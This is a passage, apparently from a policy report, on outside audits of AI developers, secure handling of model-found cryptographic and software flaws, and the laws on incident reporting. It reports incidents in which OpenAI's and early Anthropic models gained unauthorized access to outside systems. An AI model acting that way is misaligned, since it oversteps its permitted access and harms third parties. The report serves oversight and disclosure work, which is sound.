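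Anthropic's response is visible mainly in the differences between the two published versions of METR's review. Anthropic had written that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one participant had never directly answered the question. METR called this a significant issue in its original review. It dropped the point from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. Anthropic does not appear to have published a separate reply. It had the right to veto the review but allowed METR to publish it without redactions.

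This was roughly an AAL-1 exercise. METR mostly examined an argument, using material Anthropic selected, and saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations with employees.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR had less time but rawer evidence when it investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit at the end of July, then invited them back twice in August. The last visit happened because METR had complained that its set of transcripts was incomplete, and OpenAI provided a fuller one.

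METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on August 26. The three-person team had six days and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of the models' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI provided. If all three had spent eight hours a day just reading, they would have had less than seven minutes per transcript. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. METR paid nothing for about $400,000 worth of model use, as much as Brundage and colleagues expected an entire AAL-1 audit to cost.

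OpenAI also set the scope, limiting the investigation to June 26 through July 13 and excluding its own inquiry, its planned fixes and a later compromise of its systems. METR didn't see OpenAI's report on the incident before publication and didn't check the claims in it. According to The Decoder, METR had said in late July that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, so six days was only enough to begin one.

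OpenAI deserves some credit for giving outsiders access while its own investigation was still under way. But METR discovered the gaps in the first sets of transcripts only by working with them, and even the last set left out a small part of the relevant activity. An auditor checking a register would face the same difficulty if the company supplied the list of places to search.

### Anthropic's review of its own incidents

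Anthropic had a similar problem when it searched its old test runs for cases of unauthorized access. After reporting three incidents in July, it found it had overlooked a set of runs, and in September it disclosed a fourth incident from January.

On August 31, Anthropic said it planned to work with METR on an independent review. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, the company promised to give METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information with it. These terms are better than the ones METR had at OpenAI because the investigators can look for incidents that the company hasn't already found.

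The first agreement was for eight weeks, and the two sides could extend it. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December. It did publish an assessment of Anthropic on November 5, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was a separate project about the pace of research.

### Settling disputes over findings

A company should see a draft of the auditors' report, because auditors make mistakes. It can reasonably ask them to correct factual errors and remove secrets. It shouldn't be able to remove a conclusion it dislikes, but the final record should include its objections so that readers can judge how the auditors handled them. Publishing both the original and the updated review, as METR did in May, gives the company credit for fixing a problem without hiding that the problem existed.

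Under the October agreement, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

Redactions alone can remove much of the evidence behind an auditor's conclusions. For the November assessment, METR spent 11 weeks studying training data, computing records and results from unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was free to state its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table showing which important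 evidence METR could and couldn't discuss.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In comments reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. This is a serious argument, but the redactions that protect the public also protect Anthropic's business, and readers can't tell which purpose a particular redaction serves.

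Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration for such disputes. The arbitrator would need to see all the evidence but decide only whether each redaction was justified. Alternatively, a second auditor with the same access could repeat part of the work. Secrets are easier to separate from the result when the audit covers a register, because auditors could publish the number of unlisted copies they found without naming any model or location.

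### Publishing the result

A useful report gives the question the audit addressed, the level of assurance, what the auditors couldn't see, their conclusions and their reasons. The board should get the full version. The company can publish a shorter one, provided the auditors confirm that it is a fair summary.

The auditor's report also needs an expiry date. METR published its review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's August report on November 5, 113 days after the date of the models it assessed. A company now takes about that long to release its next major model. A new data center or round of training could make an auditor's conclusion about a register out of date much sooner, so the report should specify which changes would require a new check.

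In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from these models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If METR is referring to the threshold for automated research, Anthropic may have misjudged whether the models had crossed it, and that judgment helps determine whether its policy requires a full outside review.

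Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have ordered an outside review of the August report, but had not done so by the time it was published. METR and SecureBio have since agreed with the company to review separate sections. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review of the misalignment section on the report alone, and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". None of these reviews is an inventory of the dangerous capabilities Anthropic holds. The trust would be well placed to ask for one because its members have no financial stake in the findings.

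### Objections to outside auditors

Very few people can do this work. Brundage and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that specialist nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff assessing frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners. He expects a team of six to spend most of its time just keeping up with the company's documents.

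Auditing companies could recruit academics and bring in specialists for particular jobs. The shortage of experts should also matter less when auditing a register than when judging whether a model is safe, because ordinary IT auditors and software can do most of the checking. Experts would be needed mainly to decide how dangerous an unlisted file is.

Relying on a few organizations has another drawback. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the same month. This makes the companies easier to compare, but anything METR tends to overlook could go unnoticed at all four.

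Auditors also depend on companies for access, even when they take no money from them. METR, which is unusually open about this, says in its report on OpenAI that it knew a harsh investigation might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected its judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. Philanthropic funding can't fix this problem, because a well-funded auditor still needs the company's permission. A contract that guarantees several years of access would help, as long as the company couldn't end it over an unwelcome finding.

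Some members of the Trump administration have objected that the auditors are ideologically biased. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that many safety reviewers have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favor slowing AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has called outside assessments "pseudoscience". In September 2026, Trump nonetheless endorsed outside auditors in an accord he signed with technology executives, and six companies have since agreed to hire them by December 31.

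The objection has some force when auditors have to judge how likely a catastrophe is, since people with different views of AI can read the same evidence differently. But METR doesn't seem to always reach the most alarming answer, as it has twice agreed with Anthropic's low ratings for automated research. Auditors could also disclose their affiliations and work alongside people from other backgrounds, such as accountants or staff from Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, with which Anthropic is also arranging a partnership. Bias matters least when auditors only have to count the files on the register, because a second team can check the count.

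The hardest objection to answer is that a weak audit can be worse than none if it makes people stop worrying. A headline that outsiders have "approved" a company's controls will reach far more people than the paragraph about what they couldn't see. Stating the audit's limits clearly in the report helps, but auditors also need to control the summary. If they audit a register, for example, they could refuse to let the company call it "complete" and require a sentence such as "auditors searched all 400 known storage locations in March and found two unlisted copies; they did not examine offline disks".

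## Letting outsiders check secrets without spreading them

Auditors reveal very little by publishing the number of unlisted copies they found, but they can't answer every question about a hazardous finding by counting. If a company reports that it has found a way to break a widely used cipher, someone has to examine the method to know whether it works. Anyone who understands the method could then misuse it or accidentally reveal it.

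Suppose again that each person who knows a secret has a 1 percent chance per year of leaking it or being hacked. With ten people inside the company, the chance of losing the secret within a year is about 10 percent. Adding six outside reviewers raises it to about 15 percent. But without outside reviewers, the public can't tell whether the finding is real, how serious it is, or when the company reported it.

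### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. Because the flaws are mathematical, nobody can remove them by correcting a coding error. The companies said they see no immediate threat to the public and that the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

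On December 2, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that AI developers had made such discoveries. The companies had already told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, the agencies assessed the risk together with the companies and found no "immediate and widespread threat". They didn't name the affected systems. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA also told operators of national security systems to list the cryptography they depend on and move to post-quantum methods faster. Systems that can't be fixed immediately should be isolated and monitored, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

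The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The agency apparently wanted the work limited to tightly defined teams that coordinate closely with it, rather than stopped completely, according to Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. The NSA did not immediately reply to AFP's questions, according to the AFP report in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies announced no pause, and argued that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries".

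The developers restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

Even this limited disclosure gives attackers a hint. The companies recommend switching to post-quantum standards because those rely on different mathematics. The standards mainly replace older public-key systems, which let strangers communicate securely and check each other's identity, so the older systems are the obvious place to look for a weakness. This hint would be hard to avoid, because people can't replace a weak system without being told which replacement is safe.

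Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, has called at least one of the discoveries new and "valid". His statement is useful evidence, but it doesn't let anyone else judge how expensive the attack is or how soon criminals could use it. The public also can't check the companies' claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly", because the companies haven't published the dates of their reports.

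### Two attacks that Anthropic published

Anthropic handled two earlier findings much more openly. On July 28, 2026, it published attacks that Claude Mythos Preview had found on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Each cost roughly $100,000 in computing.

The HAWK attack took about 60 hours to find, develop and verify. It cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic gave the attack to HAWK's designers in June, consulted academics, and shared advance copies with the US government and industry. It then published the full method with working code. The designers withdrew HAWK from NIST's selection process the next day, as ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reports.

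AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and the attack works on a version with 7 rounds instead of the full 10. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack but still far from practical, because the attacker would first need the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages.

Anthropic could publish both attacks because neither endangered a system in use. HAWK was only a candidate, and nobody relies on 7-round AES. An attack with immediate real-world effects would be harder to handle, and the company itself wrote in July that researchers should consider what to do if a model found one.

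The two findings also differ in how easily outsiders can check them. Cryptography Engineering, a cryptographer's blog, points out that anyone can run the HAWK code against a small test version that the designers provided. Nobody can run the AES attack, so experts have to work through the argument on paper. Mythos Preview found the attack in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. An auditor with one afternoon to examine such a finding could say very little about it.

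### Thousands of unpatched flaws

Flaws in ordinary software are easier to fix than flaws in mathematics, but there are far more of them. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a program that lets partner organizations search their own software with Mythos Preview. The 10,000 serious flaws from its first month came from about 50 partners, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and the program later grew to around 200 organizations.

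Separately, Anthropic uses its models to search open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Anthropic (2026) tracks these findings on a public dashboard.

| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
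| Known to be patched | 629 |

The reported findings include 3,225 that Anthropic sent to maintainers without the outside check, so some of those may be false alarms. Subtracting the patched flaws leaves 4,458 reports with no known fix. In May the figure was 1,499, according to numbers that Coopersmith (2026) passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The number of unpatched findings nearly tripled in just over five months.

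Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day over that period. At that rate, it would need more than four years to report the remaining candidates on its list, even if its models found nothing new. Someone has to check each candidate, though many will turn out to be harmless or already known.

Several groups hold parts of this stock. Anthropic has the whole open-source list, six security firms have the flaws they review, and the maintainers of 680 projects have the reports about their own software. Each Glasswing partner has a list for its own products. An attacker who wanted a few useful flaws might be able to get them from a volunteer maintainer's email account, without breaking into Anthropic.

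The software industry's convention is to publish a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner. The deadline pushes maintainers to act, and the 45 days give users time to install the fix. Anthropic follows this approach. It reported in May that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, but some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

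The 90-day convention isn't clearing the backlog. Even if every patch known by November was for a flaw reported by May 22, more than five months earlier, 967 of those reports would still have had no known fix. Some of the reports were unchecked, and maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it. Publishing all these reports in full at the deadline would help attackers more than users. But if Anthropic extends the deadlines indefinitely, maintainers have less reason to hurry and outsiders have to trust more claims they can't check.

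The security writer Bruce Schneier made the second complaint in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He found something "fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details.

### What a published hash can prove

Anthropic's partial answer is a public ledger of hash commitments, which had 7,349 entries by November. Each entry is a hash of one finding's details, which stay secret until Anthropic publishes them. Anyone can then hash the published details and check whether the result matches the entry.

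The ledger shows more as a finding moves toward publication. At first it contains only the hash and a date. After Anthropic sends its report, the ledger also shows the discovery date and the flaw's severity. When the disclosure period ends, it shows the name of the software and the type of flaw. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the hash stays in the ledger with a note, so the company can't quietly remove its mistakes.

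A match proves that Anthropic had that exact description by the time the hash became public. It doesn't prove the date listed beside the hash, which comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the hash. An outsider who wants independent proof of the timing has to save copies of the ledger. Anthropic also needs to add random characters to a short or predictable description before hashing it, or an attacker could hash thousands of likely descriptions until one matched.

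The hash also can't prove that the flaw is real, since a description of an imaginary flaw can be hashed too. And it can't show that the ledger is complete. In June, VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, noticed that the ledger was missing a flaw Anthropic had already publicized. (The flaw is now among the public records on the dashboard.) VulnCheck could not have noticed the omission if the flaw had still been secret.

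Still, outsiders can use the ledger to count findings without seeing the secret ones. About five months into Glasswing, VulnCheck used it to calculate that only 9.8 percent of the findings had reached a maintainer.

OpenAI and Anthropic could have used the same method for the cryptographic weaknesses. If each company had published a hash of a dated report on the day of the discovery, it could later prove when it knew. A sudden hash might tip off attackers, so it would be better to publish one every day, whether or not there was anything new to report.

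### When governments keep flaws secret

Governments have faced the same choice for much longer, because a flaw that endangers their own citizens can also help them spy on an enemy. The US government decides such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under the charter the White House published in 2017, an agency that discovers a new flaw submits it to a board of representatives from about ten departments and agencies. The board weighs the danger to the public against the flaw's value for intelligence, police work and military operations. The charter favors disclosure in most cases, and every year the board must reconsider any flaw it has kept secret.

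Like Anthropic's ledger, this system is hard to check from outside. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but the rest could include the most dangerous ones. The first public annual figures, for 2023, included 39 disclosed flaws but not the number kept secret. Anthropic's program reported about 130 times as many flaws in its first year, so a board that discusses each one would be overwhelmed.

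The process also has a significant gap, because agreements with private companies can prevent agencies from disclosing flaws. In 2016 the FBI paid for a way into a terrorist's iPhone and then said it couldn't submit the flaw for review because it hadn't bought the rights to the technical details. An AI developer that demonstrated an attack to an agency without explaining it could create the same problem.

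The best-known failure involved EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The NSA reportedly used it for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen it. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and the thieves published the tool in April. In May, criminals used it to spread the WannaCry software, which locked computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. Earlier disclosure would have given victims more time to install the patch, but it might not have protected all of them, since many still hadn't installed it two months after its release.

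Secrecy has sometimes worked better for mathematical weaknesses. In the 1970s, IBM researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attacking ciphers. They designed their new cipher to resist it and, after talks with the NSA, kept the method secret. Academics rediscovered it and began publishing it in 1990. The secret lasted about 15 years and IBM's cipher was protected throughout, but designers elsewhere kept building ciphers that the method could break. Such a secret would probably not last as long today, when a model can search for new attacks for $100,000.

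### Ways to limit exposure

A company can let outsiders examine a finding under conditions that make it hard to copy. Often, they read it on company premises, on a computer with no network connection, and leave their phones and notes behind. This protects long documents better than clever ideas, since a cryptographer can memorize the main step of an attack.

Readers also see only what the company shows them. From 2010, security-cleared staff at a center in Britain examined the source code of the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. In 2019, the center's oversight board reported that the staff still couldn't be sure the code they had read was the code running in British networks. Someone reading an AI developer's report on a flaw would similarly need evidence that it was the full report.

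The company could admit only inspectors with government security clearance. The background checks and the threat of prosecution should reduce leaks, but cleared inspectors may lack the necessary expertise. Checking the AES attack would have taken specialists weeks, and few specialists in any one kind of cipher are likely to hold a clearance. Cleared inspectors also can't explain their reasons in public, so readers learn only that inspectors the government trusts were satisfied.

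With a redacted report, a few reviewers get the full text and everyone else gets a version with the dangerous parts removed. The reviewers can say whether the redactions change the conclusions, but they can't tell whether the company left something out of the full text. Flaws are also hard to redact well, since even a flaw's title can reveal it.

Sealed samples let the auditor inspect flaws later, when it is safer. The company encrypts the full details of each flaw, gives the auditor the encrypted file, and keeps the key. At this stage, the auditor knows only that the company can't swap the contents. After users have installed a patch, the auditor picks some files and asks for their keys. By the formula that nuclear inspectors use, if 10 of 100 sealed files were worthless, the auditor would have to open 26 for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the worthless ones. This works well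 for software flaws, which lose most of their value to attackers once patched, but a weakness in widely used mathematics might have to stay sealed for years.

The most promising way to verify a working attack on a cipher is to have the company run it while the auditor watches. The auditor creates ten new keys on their own computer, encrypts a random message with each, and hands over only the encrypted messages. If the company returns all ten originals, it has almost certainly broken the cipher, and the auditor has learned nothing about how the attack works. The time the company takes also puts an upper limit on how much computation the attack needs.

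Such a test can't reveal whether the company has a faster method it chose not to use. It also can't check an attack that nobody can carry out, like the one on 7-round AES. For a software flaw, the auditor should bring a fresh copy of the program, since the company could have planted a weakness in its own copy. A computer that records the attack also records how the flaw works, so it has to stay on the premises and be wiped afterward.

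Mathematicians have a more ambitious tool, the zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. A company could in principle use one to prove that it has an attack that would take too much computing power to run. Experts would still have to check that the statement meant what the company claimed. Cryptography Engineering notes the same difficulty with computer-checked proofs, which are only as good as the wording of the theorem.

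### Who should hold a dangerous finding

The simplest policy is to keep each finding within a small team at the company. This is close to what the NSA reportedly asked for, and it limits the number of people who could leak it. But the reported security ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that neither company can keep out a determined state. If a spy copied a finding, the public would keep using the vulnerable system without knowing about the weakness.

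Government control would bring better guards and people experienced in handling secrets, but it would also give the finding to agencies that have their own uses for it. *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic engineers were helping the NSA use Mythos for offensive operations. If so, the agency that advises the companies on disclosure may also benefit from delaying it. The NSA may still be acting in good faith over the cryptographic weaknesses, since it has publicly urged people to replace vulnerable systems.

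Officials may also withhold a finding for reasons unrelated to security. A US government exercise in October 2024 found 139 new ways to get around AI systems' safeguards. The government never published the results, reportedly to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

Early disclosure lets defenders start work before attackers catch up. If each of three rival groups has a 5 percent chance per month of finding the same weakness, the chance that at least one finds it within a year is about 84 percent. The true rate is unknown, but OpenAI and Anthropic both found weaknesses in deployed cryptography within months, though perhaps different ones. The HAWK attack also used well-known mathematical tools.

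Intelligence agencies expect rivals to have capable models soon. The Five Eyes alliance of English-speaking countries predicted in June 2026 or later that advanced AI hacking would be broadly available within the year, according to CyberScoop. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that most assessments put China no more than about a year behind. Both estimates concern hacking in general, so they are only a rough guide to how long a mathematical secret will last.

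The argument against publishing everything early is that replacing cryptography is slow. OpenAI and Anthropic have moved up their plans to replace the cryptography in their own systems by several years, and still don't expect to finish until the first half of 2027. Hospitals and small banks will take longer. Spies have also been collecting encrypted messages they can't yet read, and a published method for breaking the encryption could let them read some of those messages even after everyone had switched.

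The best policy therefore depends on how quickly people can fix the problem. Companies should report software flaws to maintainers as soon as the maintainers can handle them, publish a hash, and set a deadline. For weaknesses in deployed cryptography, companies should warn the public early about what to replace and keep the attack method secret for longer. A small panel of outside cryptographers, including some who don't work for an intelligence agency, could test the attack on their own keys and confirm how urgent the warning is.

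The panel should also set a date for reconsidering the secrecy, so that it doesn't continue by default. For the 2026 weaknesses, mid-2027 would be a sensible first date, because the two companies expect to have protected themselves by then and could say how hard it was.

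## Legal duties, incident reports and penalties

Most outside checks on AI developers so far have been voluntary, and the law requires much less. The main binding rules for the most advanced models are in a California act, a New York act and the European Union's AI Act. None clearly gives outsiders a right to search a developer's storage for unlisted copies of a model.

### Three laws compared

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. New York's governor signed an amended RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats much of California's wording. Both acts apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations,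 and most of their duties fall on "large" developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

The EU's AI Act describes developers' duties more briefly. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the Act requires developers of the most advanced models to track and report serious incidents and keep their models physically and digitally secure. The details are in the voluntary code of practice, mainly the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

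| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Publish and follow the company's own practices | Same | Adequate protection; the code lists measures |
| Internal use | Risk summaries to the state, normally every three months | Same | Code: risk assessment throughout a model's life |
| Outside assessment | Describe the company's approach to it | Same | Code: independent model tests, with exceptions |
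| Reporting stolen weights | Within 15 days, but only after death or injury | Within 72 hours, but only after death or injury | Code: within five days |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for safety staff; an anonymous channel | Nothing in the act | General EU whistleblower law |
| Government access | Reads companies' reports | Same; can add reporting rules | Can demand information and access to models |
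| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Inventory of holdings | None | None | Code: a registry of places that store weights |

The two states let each company set its own standard. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights. A company that promises very little can comply easily, but a company could break the law if it promises a complete register and then forgets to list a checkpoint. This gives careful companies a reason to keep their promises vague. New York requires the framework to describe these practices "in detail", which may help a little.

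Both states define catastrophic risk to include risk from a developer's "storage" of a model, but neither requires the developer to list what it stores. New York requires a disclosure statement every two years, which covers the company's names, offices, contacts and owners, including anyone who owns 5 percent of a private developer. It does not cover how many copies of the developer's best model exist. New York's new oversight office can add reporting requirements, so it might be able to ask for an inventory without a new law.

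Only the EU code comes close to requiring companies to keep a registry of stored model copies. The registry's purpose is "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters". The code's definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards, and its security duties last until the company publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them. A signatory can replace the registry with another measure that achieves the same result. The code doesn't require companies to send the registry to the EU's AI Office, but they must be able to show on request how they have followed the code.

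### Stolen weights that nobody has to report

California and New York define a "critical safety incident" in the same four ways:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

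Only the last of these can apply before anyone is harmed. A foreign intelligence service could copy the weights of a company's most dangerous model, and the company wouldn't have to tell either state until the theft injured someone.

Both acts also have a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This deadline doesn't close the gap, because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and a theft counts as one only after it has hurt someone. Read literally, neither act would require a company to warn anyone if it learned that a thief was about to use its model in an attack. The injury requirement may be meant to spare officials from reports of minor breaches, but few thefts of frontier weights would be minor.

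The EU code handles this better. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. The code counts the theft of weights as such a breach even if no one is hurt. Signatories have two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and ten if someone dies. After the first report, they must update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

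### Who can look, and who can speak up

California receives incident reports through a confidential portal, described in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* by the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The public can also report incidents there. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but from January 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary that doesn't identify companies. Neither state's act empowers officials to inspect a developer's systems, so they depend on what the company writes.

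The European Commission has more power. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to request information, gain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Officials with access to a model can test what it can do, but to find out how many copies exist, they would need to request the registry and have people able to check it. In 2025 the code's lead drafters supported expanding the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 staff.

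Officials rely on employees to report what they can't inspect themselves. California prohibits retaliation against "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they reasonably believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger, or that the act has been violated. Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company, update them every month, and normally share the reports with directors every quarter.

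This protects a biosecurity tester better than an accountant who notices a bill for an unlisted data center. The accountant could still report a violation under California's general whistleblower law, but an unlisted copy may not be a violation, and the accountant would have trouble knowing whether it was.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* points out that New York's final text lacks the whistleblower protections and outside audits in earlier drafts. The EU code mentions avoiding retaliation only as one sign of a healthy culture. Its lead authors thought existing European protections left a gap and recommended a dedicated channel to the AI Office.

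### How much a violation costs

A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year earns $1 million, the maximum penalty for one violation in California, in about 26 minutes. The EU's 3 percent would be $600 million. Unless California finds many separate violations, only the EU fine is large enough to affect whether such a company pays for a proper register. Bad publicity might cost more than the California fine, but a company can avoid it by not looking for unlisted copies.

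### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of control:

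1. The company monitors its models during training and use, including for hacking and for biological and chemical threats, and keeps them from getting into systems they shouldn't.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and makes sure someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the outsiders, and is responsible for seeing that the company fixes what they find.

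The accord's four layers are a good structure, and they include the middle layers of oversight that the EU code makes optional. But the accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The government doesn't appoint the auditors or prescribe how they should test, and the companies are to develop standards among themselves. The four layers also don't include an inventory of what the companies hold.

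*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post) reports that the administration's AI task force then met the six companies and set a deadline for hiring the auditors. Under the schedule announced on December 3, each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for controls and a review by the board are due by January 31, 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also reports the January deadline.

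The order of these dates is awkward because companies will choose auditors up to a month before agreeing on the audit criteria. An auditor who signs in December should make sure the contract allows the work to expand in February.

The accord's promises could still become enforceable in California. If a large developer puts the accord's four layers into its published framework, SB 53 requires it to follow them, and the attorney general could sue if the developer never hired the auditor it promised.

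### A review with unpublished rules

The federal government also reviews some models before release, through a voluntary process that an executive order set up on June 2, 2026. The order gives the government 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

Officials and major AI companies discussed the framework for these reviews at the White House in early August, and the government decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026) describes the resulting complaints from smaller developers in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. In a September 9 letter, a coalition of advocates asked Trump to release the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the process works like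 a licensing system that Congress never authorized.

There are reasons to keep the hazardous test questions secret, but secrecy is harder to justify for the general standards, because a small company can't prepare to meet standards it hasn't seen. Outsiders also can't tell whether reviewers ask where a developer keeps its model weights. A review before release comes too late for a model that staff have used for months, and a model that the company never releases, such as Anthropic's Model 2, might not be reviewed at all.

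### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would close the gap for stolen weights. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Obernolte introduced, defines a critical safety incident to include any "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", even if nobody is injured. Losing control of a model would also count, with or without an injury. A developer would have to report an incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened.

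Large developers would also have to have an independent auditor check every year whether they follow their own frameworks. The auditor would have access to all the records, systems and staff it reasonably needed, although the developer could require it to work on the developer's premises and restrict its notes. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee couldn't depend on the result.

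Stricter rules would apply to the biggest companies, those that had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion developing AI over the previous three years. Each would have to hire a government-licensed organization to judge whether its safety measures were adequate, including for internal use. At least every six months, that organization would send its findings to the government and the company at the same time, so that the company couldn't delay or soften them before officials saw them. However, the company would still choose and pay its reviewer, as the plants in Gujarat did.

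Companies would face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day that a reporting violation continued, so reporting a theft 30 days late could cost up to $30 million. A duty to report every unauthorized access would also give companies a good reason to keep an inventory of their holdings, which the bill does not require.

### A copy at an unlisted site

Suppose the developer from the earlier example operates in both states and has signed the EU code. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, an internal auditor reviewing cloud bills finds a storage account at a site that isn't on the register. The account contains a file whose hash matches V6, the version without refusals.

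The head of security contains it. Staff cut the account's network connections, cancel every login that can open it, and stop the key-management system from releasing V6's key to that site. They keep the file for now because it is evidence, and they suspend any automatic deletion of logs. The register gets a provisional entry that day. If investigators copy the disk to study it, their copy needs an entry too.

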